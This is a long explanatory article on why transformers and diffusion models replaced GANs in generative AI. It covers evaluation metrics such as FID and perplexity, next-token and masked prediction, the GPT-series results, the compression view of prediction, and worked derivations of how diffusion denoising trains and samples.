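# Why transformers and diffusion models, trained on unlabelled data at scale, displaced GANs in generative AI

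## What are GANs, transformers and diffusion models?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on existing examples. From 2014 until about 2020, the best-known image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other. Transformers and diffusion models have since taken over. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on transformers that predict text one piece at a time, and most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. A GAN and a transformer are different sorts of thing, and one system can be both, so it is misleading to describe the change as a contest between three rival designs, as people often do.

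### Data, objectives and gradients

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, writes it as height by width by three colour channels, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers. Nearly every possible setting of those numbers looks like static, but a tiny share look like photographs, and some photographs (a dog on grass) are likelier than others (a dog on a piano). Researchers describe these likelihoods with a probability distribution over all possible images, called the data distribution. They can't observe it directly, so they treat the training data as samples from it. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) defines the goal of generative modelling as producing new samples that follow the same distribution. The network that produces them is called the generator. The same framework applies to text, which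 software first cuts into tokens (words or fragments of words).

A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training needs an objective, also called a loss, which is a single number that measures how badly the network is doing on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss shows how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each parameter were increased slightly. The training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new batches hundreds of thousands of times.

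Developers usually train models in stages. Pretraining is the first, general stage on a large dataset, and post-training is anything that follows it. A label is an annotation attached to an example but not part of it, such as the word "broccoli" stored with a photograph. In unconditional generation, the user asks for an image and gets whatever the generator produces. In conditional generation, the user supplies an input, such as a class name or a text prompt, and the generator should draw only from the part of the distribution that matches it. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) introduced conditional generation to GANs within months of their invention.

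### An objective, an architecture and a sampling procedure

A GAN is defined by its objective. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) paired a generator, which turns random noise into a sample, with a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. The discriminator trains to get this right, and the generator trains to make the discriminator wrong. The objective doesn't fix the architecture of either network. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that in theory any differentiable function would work, and they mostly used multilayer perceptrons, the most basic kind of network.

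A transformer is an architecture, or layout, for the computation inside a neural network. It takes a sequence of tokens and repeatedly updates each one with information from the others, using weights computed from their content. This operation is called attention. The architecture does not determine what the network is trained to do. Most language models are transformers trained to predict the next token, but that objective is older than the architecture. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces neural language models back to at least 2003, fourteen years before the transformer appeared.

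Diffusion combines a training objective with a sampling procedure. In training, the program adds a known amount of noise to a real image and the network estimates that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. Many recent models use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) classes flow matching as a form of diffusion. Diffusion, too, can use different kinds of network.

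Researchers have used different network architectures with both diffusion and GAN training. Early diffusion models used the U-Net, a mainly convolutional network (one that scans an image with small local filters). Researchers adopted it from PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and it had already worked well in conditional GANs. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, then replaced the U-Net with a transformer, kept the diffusion objective, and beat all earlier diffusion models on a standard benchmark. They concluded that the U-Net's built-in assumptions about images were not crucial. By 2025, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), transformers had replaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models. StyleGAN and BigGAN, the most admired GANs of 2019, were convolutional, but *TransGAN* (2021) built both of a GAN's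 networks from transformers without convolutions.

| Objective | Mainly convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | StyleGAN, BigGAN | TransGAN |
| Denoising (diffusion) | U-Net models from 2020 on | Diffusion Transformer of Peebles and Xie |
| Predicting the next element | PixelCNN++ | Current language models |

GANs can also learn from unlabelled data, so the newer methods' ability to do so, though a popular explanation for the shift, cannot by itself account for it. A GAN's discriminator does need to be trained on which images are real, but the training program can label them automatically because it generated the others itself. On ImageNet, the collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers most often use to compare image generators, GANs and diffusion models are usually both given class labels. The term "unlabelled" is also ambiguous, since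 Pillutla and colleagues describe next-token training as supervised classification.

### How researchers score a generator

A generator can fail by producing things unlike the real data or by leaving out things the real data contains. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed a separate score for each failure, and Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues simplified the method in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). They pass 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through a pretrained classifier, which turns each image into a list of features that can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. They then draw a sphere around each real point, reaching to its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres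 drawn the same way around the generated points.

Recall therefore measures coverage. A generator that omits whole kinds of example, a failure called mode collapse, scores badly on it. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues restricted StyleGAN to its most typical faces, the pictures were good but resembled each other in pose, colour and background, so precision was high and recall was low.

The score that most papers report is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which folds both failures into one number. It also compares features, this time 2,048 of them per image, from a network called Inception-v3 that its developers trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's classes. FID summarises the real features by their mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r, summarises the generated ones by μ_g and Σ_g, and measures the gap:

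$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

FID combines poor image quality and missing variety into one score, which can hide which failure a model has. In the 2019 tests, FID was almost equal for a StyleGAN that made good but less varied faces and one that broke nearly every face. BigGAN's FID for the class "Broccoli" was quite good, although recall showed that it had missed much of the variety. FID also compares only means and covariances, which unrecognisable images can match. *Cursive* (2026) cites a result in which such images scored better than real photographs held back from training.

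A subtler problem with FID comes from the ImageNet classes. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of a generated portrait most affected FID. ImageNet has no class for people, and the sensitive regions were often outside the face, over things like seat belts and bow ties. They then generated 250,000 faces and drew 50,000 of them with weights chosen to lower FID. FID fell by 66 per cent, from 5.30 to 1.78, with the same generator and no clear visual gain. The same distance computed with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, fell by about 4 per cent.

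This matters for GANs because some of them use ImageNet-trained networks inside the discriminator, so the generator trains against much the same features that FID measures. Projected FastGAN, one of these models, matched StyleGAN2 on FID but distorted faces far more often. StyleGAN-XL, which also has a strong published score, uses the same kind of discriminator.

Human judgements are the best check on whether FID favours GANs or diffusion models. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) paid more than 1,000 people to judge whether single images were real or fake, covering 41 models trained without outside data on four datasets. Diffusion images fooled people most often on three of the datasets and did about as well as GAN images on the fourth, a set of faces. Yet GANs often had the lower (better) FID. The human test measured realism,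 not variety, but the team found that differences in variety did not explain the mismatch. If anything, then, FID was biased towards GANs in this period, so a quirk of the score is unlikely to explain diffusion's rise on FID tables.

Stein and colleagues recommended replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, whose features agreed better with human judgements. The swap helps, but *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that the link between the score and image quality still varied with the choice of real images. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that real ImageNet validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training set, and that several generators now get lower, nominally better scores, although people can still tell their images from real ones. Yang and colleagues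 also post-trained a generator directly on FID and reached 0.72, but training on other features gave better pictures and a worse FID.

Despite these problems, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues regard FID as dependable for following one training run or spotting a failed one, but they warn about using it to compare very different architectures or training set-ups. Comparisons between GANs and diffusion models are of this kind, so small differences in FID deserve little weight here.

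The standard score for text is perplexity, which *Are These Even Words?* (2025) defines as the exponential of a model's average cross-entropy per token. The cross-entropy for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, and a lower perplexity means that the model gave the actual text a higher probability. Perplexity depends on how the text is split into tokens, so *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) advises comparing models with different tokenizers by bits per character or per byte. Low perplexity does not guarantee good writing. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), where one language model was used to score text from others, one of the lowest perplexities went to a passage that merely repeated itself.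 *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with the lower perplexity can mean choosing the less accurate one.

An ordinary GAN has no perplexity, because it produces samples without assigning them probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues had to fit a rough density estimate to their GAN's samples to get a likelihood. There is no commonly used metric for ranking a GAN, an image diffusion model and a language model against one another.

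### Five candidate causes

Five things changed at roughly the same time: the objective, the architecture, the data, the compute (the amount of calculation spent on training and sampling) and researchers' choices about what to work on. Comparing scores alone doesn't separate their effects. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, BigGAN has an FID of 6.95 and the Diffusion Transformer 2.27 (lower is better), but the models differ in more than their objectives. The Diffusion Transformer has about six times as many parameters, uses a transformer, and works in a latent space, a compressed version of the image that a decoder later turns back into pixels. It also makes 500 passes through the network for each image, while BigGAN makes one.

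Recent GANs allow a better comparison. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) kept the adversarial objective, adopted the transformer and the latent space, and reached 2.18 in a single pass. The same team's follow-up, *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026), reached 1.56. Much of BigGAN's deficit therefore came from something other than the adversarial objective. This evidence is limited, because these GANs came years after the Diffusion Transformer, the 2025 model's discriminator used features from DINOv2, and the best many-step diffusion model in the 2026 paper's comparison scores 1.13. ImageNet results are also weak evidence about training on captioned images from the whole web.

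Researchers' choices are the hardest cause to identify from a table, because a method that few people improve will fall behind whatever its merits. Hyun, Lee and Heo wrote in 2025 that the scaling of GANs remained underexplored.

### From 2014 to 2022, and now

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues introduce GANs; a conditional version follows in November |
| 2015 | Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues publish an early diffusion model |
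| 2017 | Vaswani and colleagues introduce the transformer; Heusel and colleagues introduce FID |
| 2019 | StyleGAN and BigGAN are the state of the art in image generation |
| 2020 | Ho and colleagues pair diffusion with the U-Net |
| 2021 | TransGAN drops convolutions; Rombach and colleagues move diffusion into a latent space |
| 2022 | DALL-E 2 and Imagen generate images from text prompts by diffusion; in December Peebles and Xie publish the Diffusion Transformer |

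In 2026 the leading text generators are still transformers that developers pretrain to predict the next token and then post-train for use. For images and video, Lu's textbook (August 2026) calls diffusion the driving force behind the best current systems and presents diffusion transformers among their main architectures. *Image Generation Models* (March 2026), a technical history, says modern image generators typically combine text conditioning, a transformer and an elaborate sampling method.

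## How does raw text supply its own training signal?

Raw text can train a network to predict the next word because the text already contains the correct answer. If a passage begins "The ship left the", the training program reads the target, "harbour", from the next position in the file. A passage of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand such exercises without an annotator. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

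### Next-token prediction

The method rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole text into a product of simpler ones. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. This rule holds for any ordering of the tokens, but text has a natural one. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) traces this way of modelling language back to 1980. A network that gives a probability to every possible next token therefore also gives one to every possible text. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

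Training should make real text probable. A product of thousands of small numbers is awkward to compute, so the program takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and flips the sign to get a loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here θ are the network's parameters. Statisticians call minimizing this loss maximum likelihood estimation, because the parameters with the lowest loss give the training text the highest probability. Dividing the loss by n gives the average cross-entropy per token, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity.

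Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 to the only four candidates for the next token, and the text continues with the second. The loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.386 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), which equals exactly 2 bits. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the network had given all four tokens equal probability.

To see how the loss corrects the network, start from the raw scores, called logits, that the network produces for the candidates. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

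$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If c is the correct token, the loss becomes −z_c + ln Σ e^{z_k}, and its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=p_j-y_j$$

where y_j is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The gradient in the example is therefore (0.5, −0.75, 0.15, 0.10). Moving against it raises the score of the second token and lowers the others, most of all the first, which had the most undeserved probability. If the program could subtract this whole gradient from the logits, the correct token's probability would go from 0.25 to about 0.50. In practice the steps are much smaller, since the same parameters have to serve every other text. GPT-2, the model that Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each position in a text corrects 50,257 scores at once.

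Maximum likelihood punishes some errors much more than others. Averaged over the data distribution, the cross-entropy differs only by a constant from the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the data's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

The constant is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that natural language has some entropy, so the loss can never reach zero.

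The sum weights each text by how often it occurs in the data, so the loss rises sharply wherever the model gives real text almost no probability. A real token with a predicted probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats, about ten times the loss in the example, and a probability of zero would make the loss infinite. The penalty for generating nonsense is much smaller. A model that reproduces the data distribution perfectly half the time and writes gibberish the other half has a loss at most 0.69 nats (ln 2) higher than a perfect model's on any whole text, however long. Next-token training therefore favours covering all the data over making every sample good. An ordinary GAN assigns no probabilities, so it has no equivalent penalty for missing parts of the data.

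### The causal mask and BERT's masked prediction

A transformer processes all the tokens of a passage together, and attention lets each position draw on every other one. During next-token training, a network that had access to the next token would copy it, so a causal mask blocks attention to later positions. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions and then turns the scores into weights. Before that conversion, the mask sets every score that points to a later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The output at position 10 then depends only on tokens 1 to 10, so the network has to predict token 11 without access to it.

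With the mask in every layer, one pass through the network makes a separate prediction at each position, and all of them contribute to the gradient. Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million predictions per parameter update. A recurrent network, the usual choice for text before the transformer, can't process positions in parallel. It reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward, so it must finish position 499 before it can start on position 500. The transformer has this advantage only during training, because it also has to generate text one token at a time.

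BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, used a different kind of mask. Its training program hid about 15 per cent of the tokens in a passage, and the network predicted them from the words on both sides. To fill the gap in "The ship left the ___ at dawn", BERT could use the whole sentence, including "at dawn", whereas a causal model could use only the words before the gap. The loss was again the cross-entropy, but only over the hidden tokens, so a passage of 1,000 tokens gave about 150 predictions instead of about 1,000. Multiplying BERT's predictions together also does not give the probability of a text, so there is no direct way to generate text with it.

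Models that could see the words on both sides of a gap had an advantage in understanding text. Radford, Wu and colleagues conceded that BERT had shown one-directional models to be inefficient. As late as 2020, a fine-tuned system built on BERT beat the much larger GPT-3 at picking the right ending for a story, by 91.8 per cent to 87.7. Next-token prediction became the standard because it produced a model that could write, and so could attempt any task with an answer in words, even though it wasn't more accurate at every task.

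### What the transformer added

Next-token prediction is older than the transformer, so the two can be tested separately. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues did this in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018) with GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. They pretrained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in books, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled examples of each task. Its average score on eight language tasks was 74.7. The average fell to 69.1 when they replaced the transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory, the standard recurrent network), and to 59.9 when they kept the transformer but skipped the pretraining.

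Pretraining added 14.8 points and the transformer architecture added 5.6, so a pretrained LSTM beat a transformer without pretraining by 9.2 points. The LSTM also beat the pretrained transformer on one of the eight tasks, detecting paraphrases. Because the LSTM had only one layer and the transformer had twelve, some of the 5.6 points may be due to the difference in depth.

Kaplan and colleagues compared the two architectures more closely. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same text with the same context length, and measured the loss separately for tokens early and late in the passage. The LSTMs did as well as transformers on early tokens but worse on later ones, which showed that transformers made better use of distant context. This fits their designs, since attention can reach any earlier token directly, whereas an LSTM has to compress all earlier tokens into a summary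 of fixed size. Among transformers, the exact layout had little effect on the loss. A wide 6-layer model came within 3 per cent of the loss of a 48-layer one of similar size.

Later work suggests that the particular design of earlier recurrent networks held them back. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, at equal training compute. The xLSTM performed better at every context length tested, and its lead grew with context length because the compute needed for attention rises with the square of the number of tokens. The transformer made large-scale next-token training practical, but this result makes it hard to argue that only a transformer could have done so.

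### From prediction to general ability

GPT-1 still needed labelled examples to adapt to each task. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues added one output layer and rewrote each task as a single sequence of tokens. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, for example, they joined the two with a separator. Three passes through the labelled data were usually enough. The model beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets, including one on choosing the right ending for a story (86.5 per cent, up from 77.6) and one on answering questions from school English exams (59.0, up from 53.3). On a logical inference set with only 2,490 examples, it scored 56.0, below an earlier system's 61.7.

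GPT-1 could do some tasks before any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, its developers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the network gave a higher probability to "positive" or to "negative". Performance on tests like this rose steadily during pretraining, although the training objective did not include these tasks.

In the GPT-2 paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues took this further, arguing that a sufficiently varied collection of web pages already contains demonstrations of many tasks. For example, an English article may quote a French sentence and then translate it, and a network that predicts the article well has to predict the translation. They also argued that when a labelled task is written out as text, with the question followed by the answer, the loss for the task is just the next-token loss on the answer. A perfect predictor of such text would therefore be perfect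 at the task. They added that training might not get there in practice, and that in early experiments learning was much slower than with explicit supervision.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested the idea with GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1. Without any training on the test tasks, GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on seven of eight standard language modelling tests. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a document, it scored 55 on F1 (a measure of overlap with the reference answers). This matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 labelled questions, though humans score about 89.

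Other results were weak. When the team added "TL;DR:" to a news article to prompt GPT-2 for a summary, the result was barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2's score dropped by 6.4 points without the hint, so the hint had some effect. Its translations into French were slightly worse than word-by-word substitution from an automatically built dictionary. Its translations from French into English were better, which surprised the team because they had filtered out non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. It answered 4.1 per cent of factual questions correctly. The team described its unaided performance as still far from usable.

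GPT-3 was the same kind of model at a much larger scale. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They tested the largest with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stayed fixed during these tests, so any adaptation took place as it processed the prompt. The researchers called this in-context learning.

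| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage (% correct) | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| CoQA: questions about a document (F1) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions: facts from memory (% correct) | 4.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 |

GPT-2's prompt for Natural Questions included sample questions and answers, so the fair comparison for its 4.1 is with GPT-3's 29.9.

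In LAMBADA, the missing word always ends a sentence. An ordinary prompt doesn't indicate this, so a language model also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones in the prompt. This raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. With only one solved example, even GPT-3 did worse than with none. On most tasks, the gain from including examples grew with model size.

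GPT-3 still did poorly on some inference and reading tests, and on Natural Questions it trailed a fine-tuned model that got 36.6 per cent. The team tried to remove test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Their later analysis found that the leftover questions had little effect on scores for most datasets.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the prompt or only recognises tasks from its training data. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes an account closer to recognition. A real document tends to stick to one subject, so a good predictor must infer from the early part what sort of document it is. In the same way, it must infer from a prompt full of examples what the examples have in common. When the team trained networks on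 small artificial documents with this structure, in-context learning appeared in LSTMs as well as in transformers. This again suggests that in-context learning depends more on the training objective and the data than on the architecture.

These scores are now out of date, but prompting has become the normal way to use a language model. The larger change since then has been in the training that follows pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on all three GPT papers, described this change in an interview with the podcaster Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He said that laboratories scaled up pretraining from roughly 2020 to 2025, then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a score for each attempt supplies the training signal. Based on what people were saying publicly, he believed that laboratories were already using more compute for reinforcement learning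 than for pretraining. He still credited pretraining with two great strengths: it has a huge amount of data, and nobody has to think hard about which data to choose.

### Prediction as compression

Sutskever argues that guessing the next token can teach a network about translation or arithmetic because predicting text well means compressing it well, and good compression requires a model of whatever produced the text.

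The link between prediction and compression is exact, apart from a small rounding overhead. Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to turn text into a compressed file from which the original can be recovered perfectly. Each token takes up about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026), so the token in the worked example above would take 2 bits. Adding up these sizes over a text gives the cross-entropy loss in bits, so a model with a lower loss on a text can store it in less space (*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, 2024).

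Sutskever built an argument about unlabelled data on this link in a talk transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. Take two files, X with unlabelled text and Y with the data for some task. A good enough compressor, given both files joined together, will use patterns in X to shorten Y, so the joint file should be no longer than the two separate ones:

$$C(X,Y)\le C(X)+C(Y)$$

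Here C is the compressed length. Any saving measures the structure that X and Y share, which is how much the unlabelled text can help with the task. If X is random noise, there is no saving and nothing to learn. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data. No computer can do this in general, but Sutskever regards training a large network as an approximate search over programs, one that improves as the network grows.

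Several experiments fit the argument. Manning's book chapter *Simplicity Hidden in Complexity* describes one from 2017, in which OpenAI researchers trained an LSTM to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron came to track whether the review was favourable, since that helps predict the words that follow. Sutskever's talk describes a similar 2020 experiment with images. A transformer trained to predict pixels one by one developed features that a simple classifier could use to recognise objects, and models that predicted pixels better also gave better recognition. On ImageNet, the transformer came close to the best methods of the time for learning without labels.

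*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) tested language models directly as compressors. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of ImageNet photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for the PNG format, and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. These figures leave out the model itself, which takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. This is a large omission for a theory that favours the shortest total description, because that total includes the model.

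The argument is weakest where it infers from good prediction that a model has learned what causes the data. Sutskever stated this inference strongly in a March 2023 interview with Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a case in which the underlying reality is known. They simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict sequences of the planets' positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force at each point, which should have been easy for a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics. Its force predictions were poor, and the law of gravity they implied was nonsensical and varied between slices of the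 data.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. The networks tended to treat two positions alike if the same next moves were legal in both, even when the boards differed. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned collections of narrow rules that worked for the training task but not for new ones. They compare this to Kepler, whose ellipses predicted the planets' paths almost perfectly without any notion of force.

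These experiments count against Sutskever's claim as he worded it, because a network can predict very well without representing the cause. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, and modelling the underlying process is only one way to do that. The experiments are weaker evidence about large language models, which train on far more varied data than orbits or board games. A shortcut that works on one kind of text may fail on the next, which could make a more general model the more efficient solution, but the orbit experiment doesn't test this. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

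## How does removing noise train an image generator?

A language model handles uncertainty by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. An image model cannot do the same for every possible way to fill in a missing piece of a photograph. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels holds 768 colour values with 256 possible settings each, so the number of possible patches has about 1,850 digits.

In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra considered this obstacle the main reason self-supervised learning had done less for vision than for language. They suspected that researchers might never find a way to represent a suitable probability distribution over all possible video frames. A network can predict one colour value at a time, with only 256 options for each, but a picture of 256 by 256 pixels then takes 196,608 predictions in a row. Diffusion models avoid the list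 of options by learning to remove noise.

### One training step

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, reduced several versions of the method to one simple form. The training program repeats these steps:

1. Take a real image y from the dataset.
2. Pick a noise level σ at random.
3. Draw Gaussian noise ε (one random number for each colour value, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and compute the noisy image x = y + σε.
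4. Give the network x and σ, and get back its prediction of the clean image, D(x; σ).
5. Compute the squared error between the prediction and y, and adjust the parameters to reduce it.

The loss at one noise level is the average of this error over images and noise:

$$L(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{y,\varepsilon}\,\lVert D(y+\sigma\varepsilon;\sigma)-y\rVert^2$$

As with next-token prediction, the data supply the target. The noise is new each time, so one photograph provides an unlimited number of exercises.

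The noise schedule sets which noise levels the method uses. For images whose colour values have a standard deviation of 0.5, Karras and colleagues generated pictures using noise levels from 80, which hides the image completely, down to 0.002. They concentrated training on the middle of the range because very faint noise is hard to detect and hardly matters, and under very heavy noise no network can do much better than predict the average of the dataset.

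The network can predict the noise ε instead of the image y. Since y = x − σε, and x and σ are known, either prediction can be calculated from the other. The squared error for the image is σ² times the squared error for the noise, so changing the target changes how much each noise level counts in the loss.

### Why the best prediction is an average

Many different clean images can produce the same noisy one. Suppose a photograph of a dog is so noisy that its ears could be up or down. The network must output a single picture, and the squared error is lowest, on average, for a compromise between the two. If the clean image is y_i with probability w_i, the expected loss is

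$$\sum_i w_i\,\lVert D-y_i\rVert^2$$

Its derivative with respect to D is 2Σw_i(D − y_i), which is zero when D = Σw_i y_i. The best prediction is therefore the mean of all the clean images that fit, each weighted by its probability. *Noisier2Noise* (2019) makes the same point about ordinary photo restoration, where the best estimate is this kind of mean rather than an exact reconstruction. If one plausible image shows a dog with raised ears and another shows it with lowered ears, their mean has two faint pairs of ears. Denoisers trained on squared error therefore often give over-smooth pictures with too little detail, as Xie, Yuan and colleagues note in *Diffusion Model for Generative Image Denoising* (2023).

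A dataset of single numbers shows the effect exactly. Let the clean value be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let x be the noisy value. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of +1 and −1 are in proportion to exp(−(x−1)²/2σ²) and exp(−(x+1)²/2σ²). The terms that +1 and −1 share cancel, which leaves the mean as

$$D(x;\sigma)=\frac{e^{x/\sigma^2}-e^{-x/\sigma^2}}{e^{x/\sigma^2}+e^{-x/\sigma^2}}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

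Suppose the noisy value is x = 1. With light noise (σ = 0.5), the ideal denoiser returns 0.999. With heavy noise (σ = 2), the clean value is +1 with a probability of only 62 per cent, and the ideal denoiser returns 0.245. Predicting +1 would give an average squared error of 1.51, compared with 0.94 for 0.245, so training favours 0.245 even though that value never occurs in the data.

Karras and colleagues derived the same kind of formula for real images. It averages the training images, weighting each image y_i in proportion to exp(−‖x − y_i‖²/2σ²). They computed this average directly for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and it approached the mean of the whole dataset as the noise increased.

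In this formula, the nearest training image outweighs all the others when the noise is faint, so a network that minimised the training loss perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Diffusion models produce new images because their networks don't fit the formula exactly. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM, also the method's name), Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) checked for memorisation by comparing how well their model encoded training and unseen images. The difference was at most 0.03 bits per colour value, which suggested that the model had not simply stored the training set.

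### From blurred averages to a sharp image

To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise at the highest level. The network predicts the clean image, and the program moves part of the way towards that prediction:

$$x_{\text{next}}=D(x;\sigma)+\frac{\sigma_{\text{next}}}{\sigma}\,\bigl(x-D(x;\sigma)\bigr)$$

The difference x − D is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture. The program keeps a fraction σ_next/σ of that noise, then runs the network again on the slightly cleaner picture. If the program went straight to σ_next = 0, it would output the blurred average D.

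The +1/−1 example needs only four steps. Starting from x = 1 at σ = 2, a single jump would give 0.245, but halving the noise level three times before the final jump gives a different result:

| Noise level σ | Current value x | Prediction tanh(x/σ²) | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.553 | 0.588 |
| 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.982 | 0.785 |
| 0.25 | 0.785 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

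A start at −1 leads to −1 in the same way. Positive and negative starting noise are equally likely, so over many runs the program produces each value about half the time, which matches the data.

Each small step makes some clean images less plausible, so the next average covers fewer of them. For example, once the noisy outline looks more like raised ears, later averages give little weight to dogs with lowered ears, and the lowered pair fades from the prediction. Ho and colleagues displayed the network's prediction at every stage of sampling and found that large features appeared first and details last. *Deblurring via Stochastic Refinement* (2021) reports a similar effect when repairing blurred photographs. The first prediction was too smooth and lacked texture, but sampling turned it into crisp pictures that differed from run to run.

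Small steps also have a mathematical justification, which *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) used in the first diffusion model. The clean images that fit a noisy one may form many separate clusters, which a mean describes badly. But if the step is small enough, the possible slightly less noisy versions of the image form a bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and variance. The noise schedule can fix the variance, so the network only has to predict the mean.

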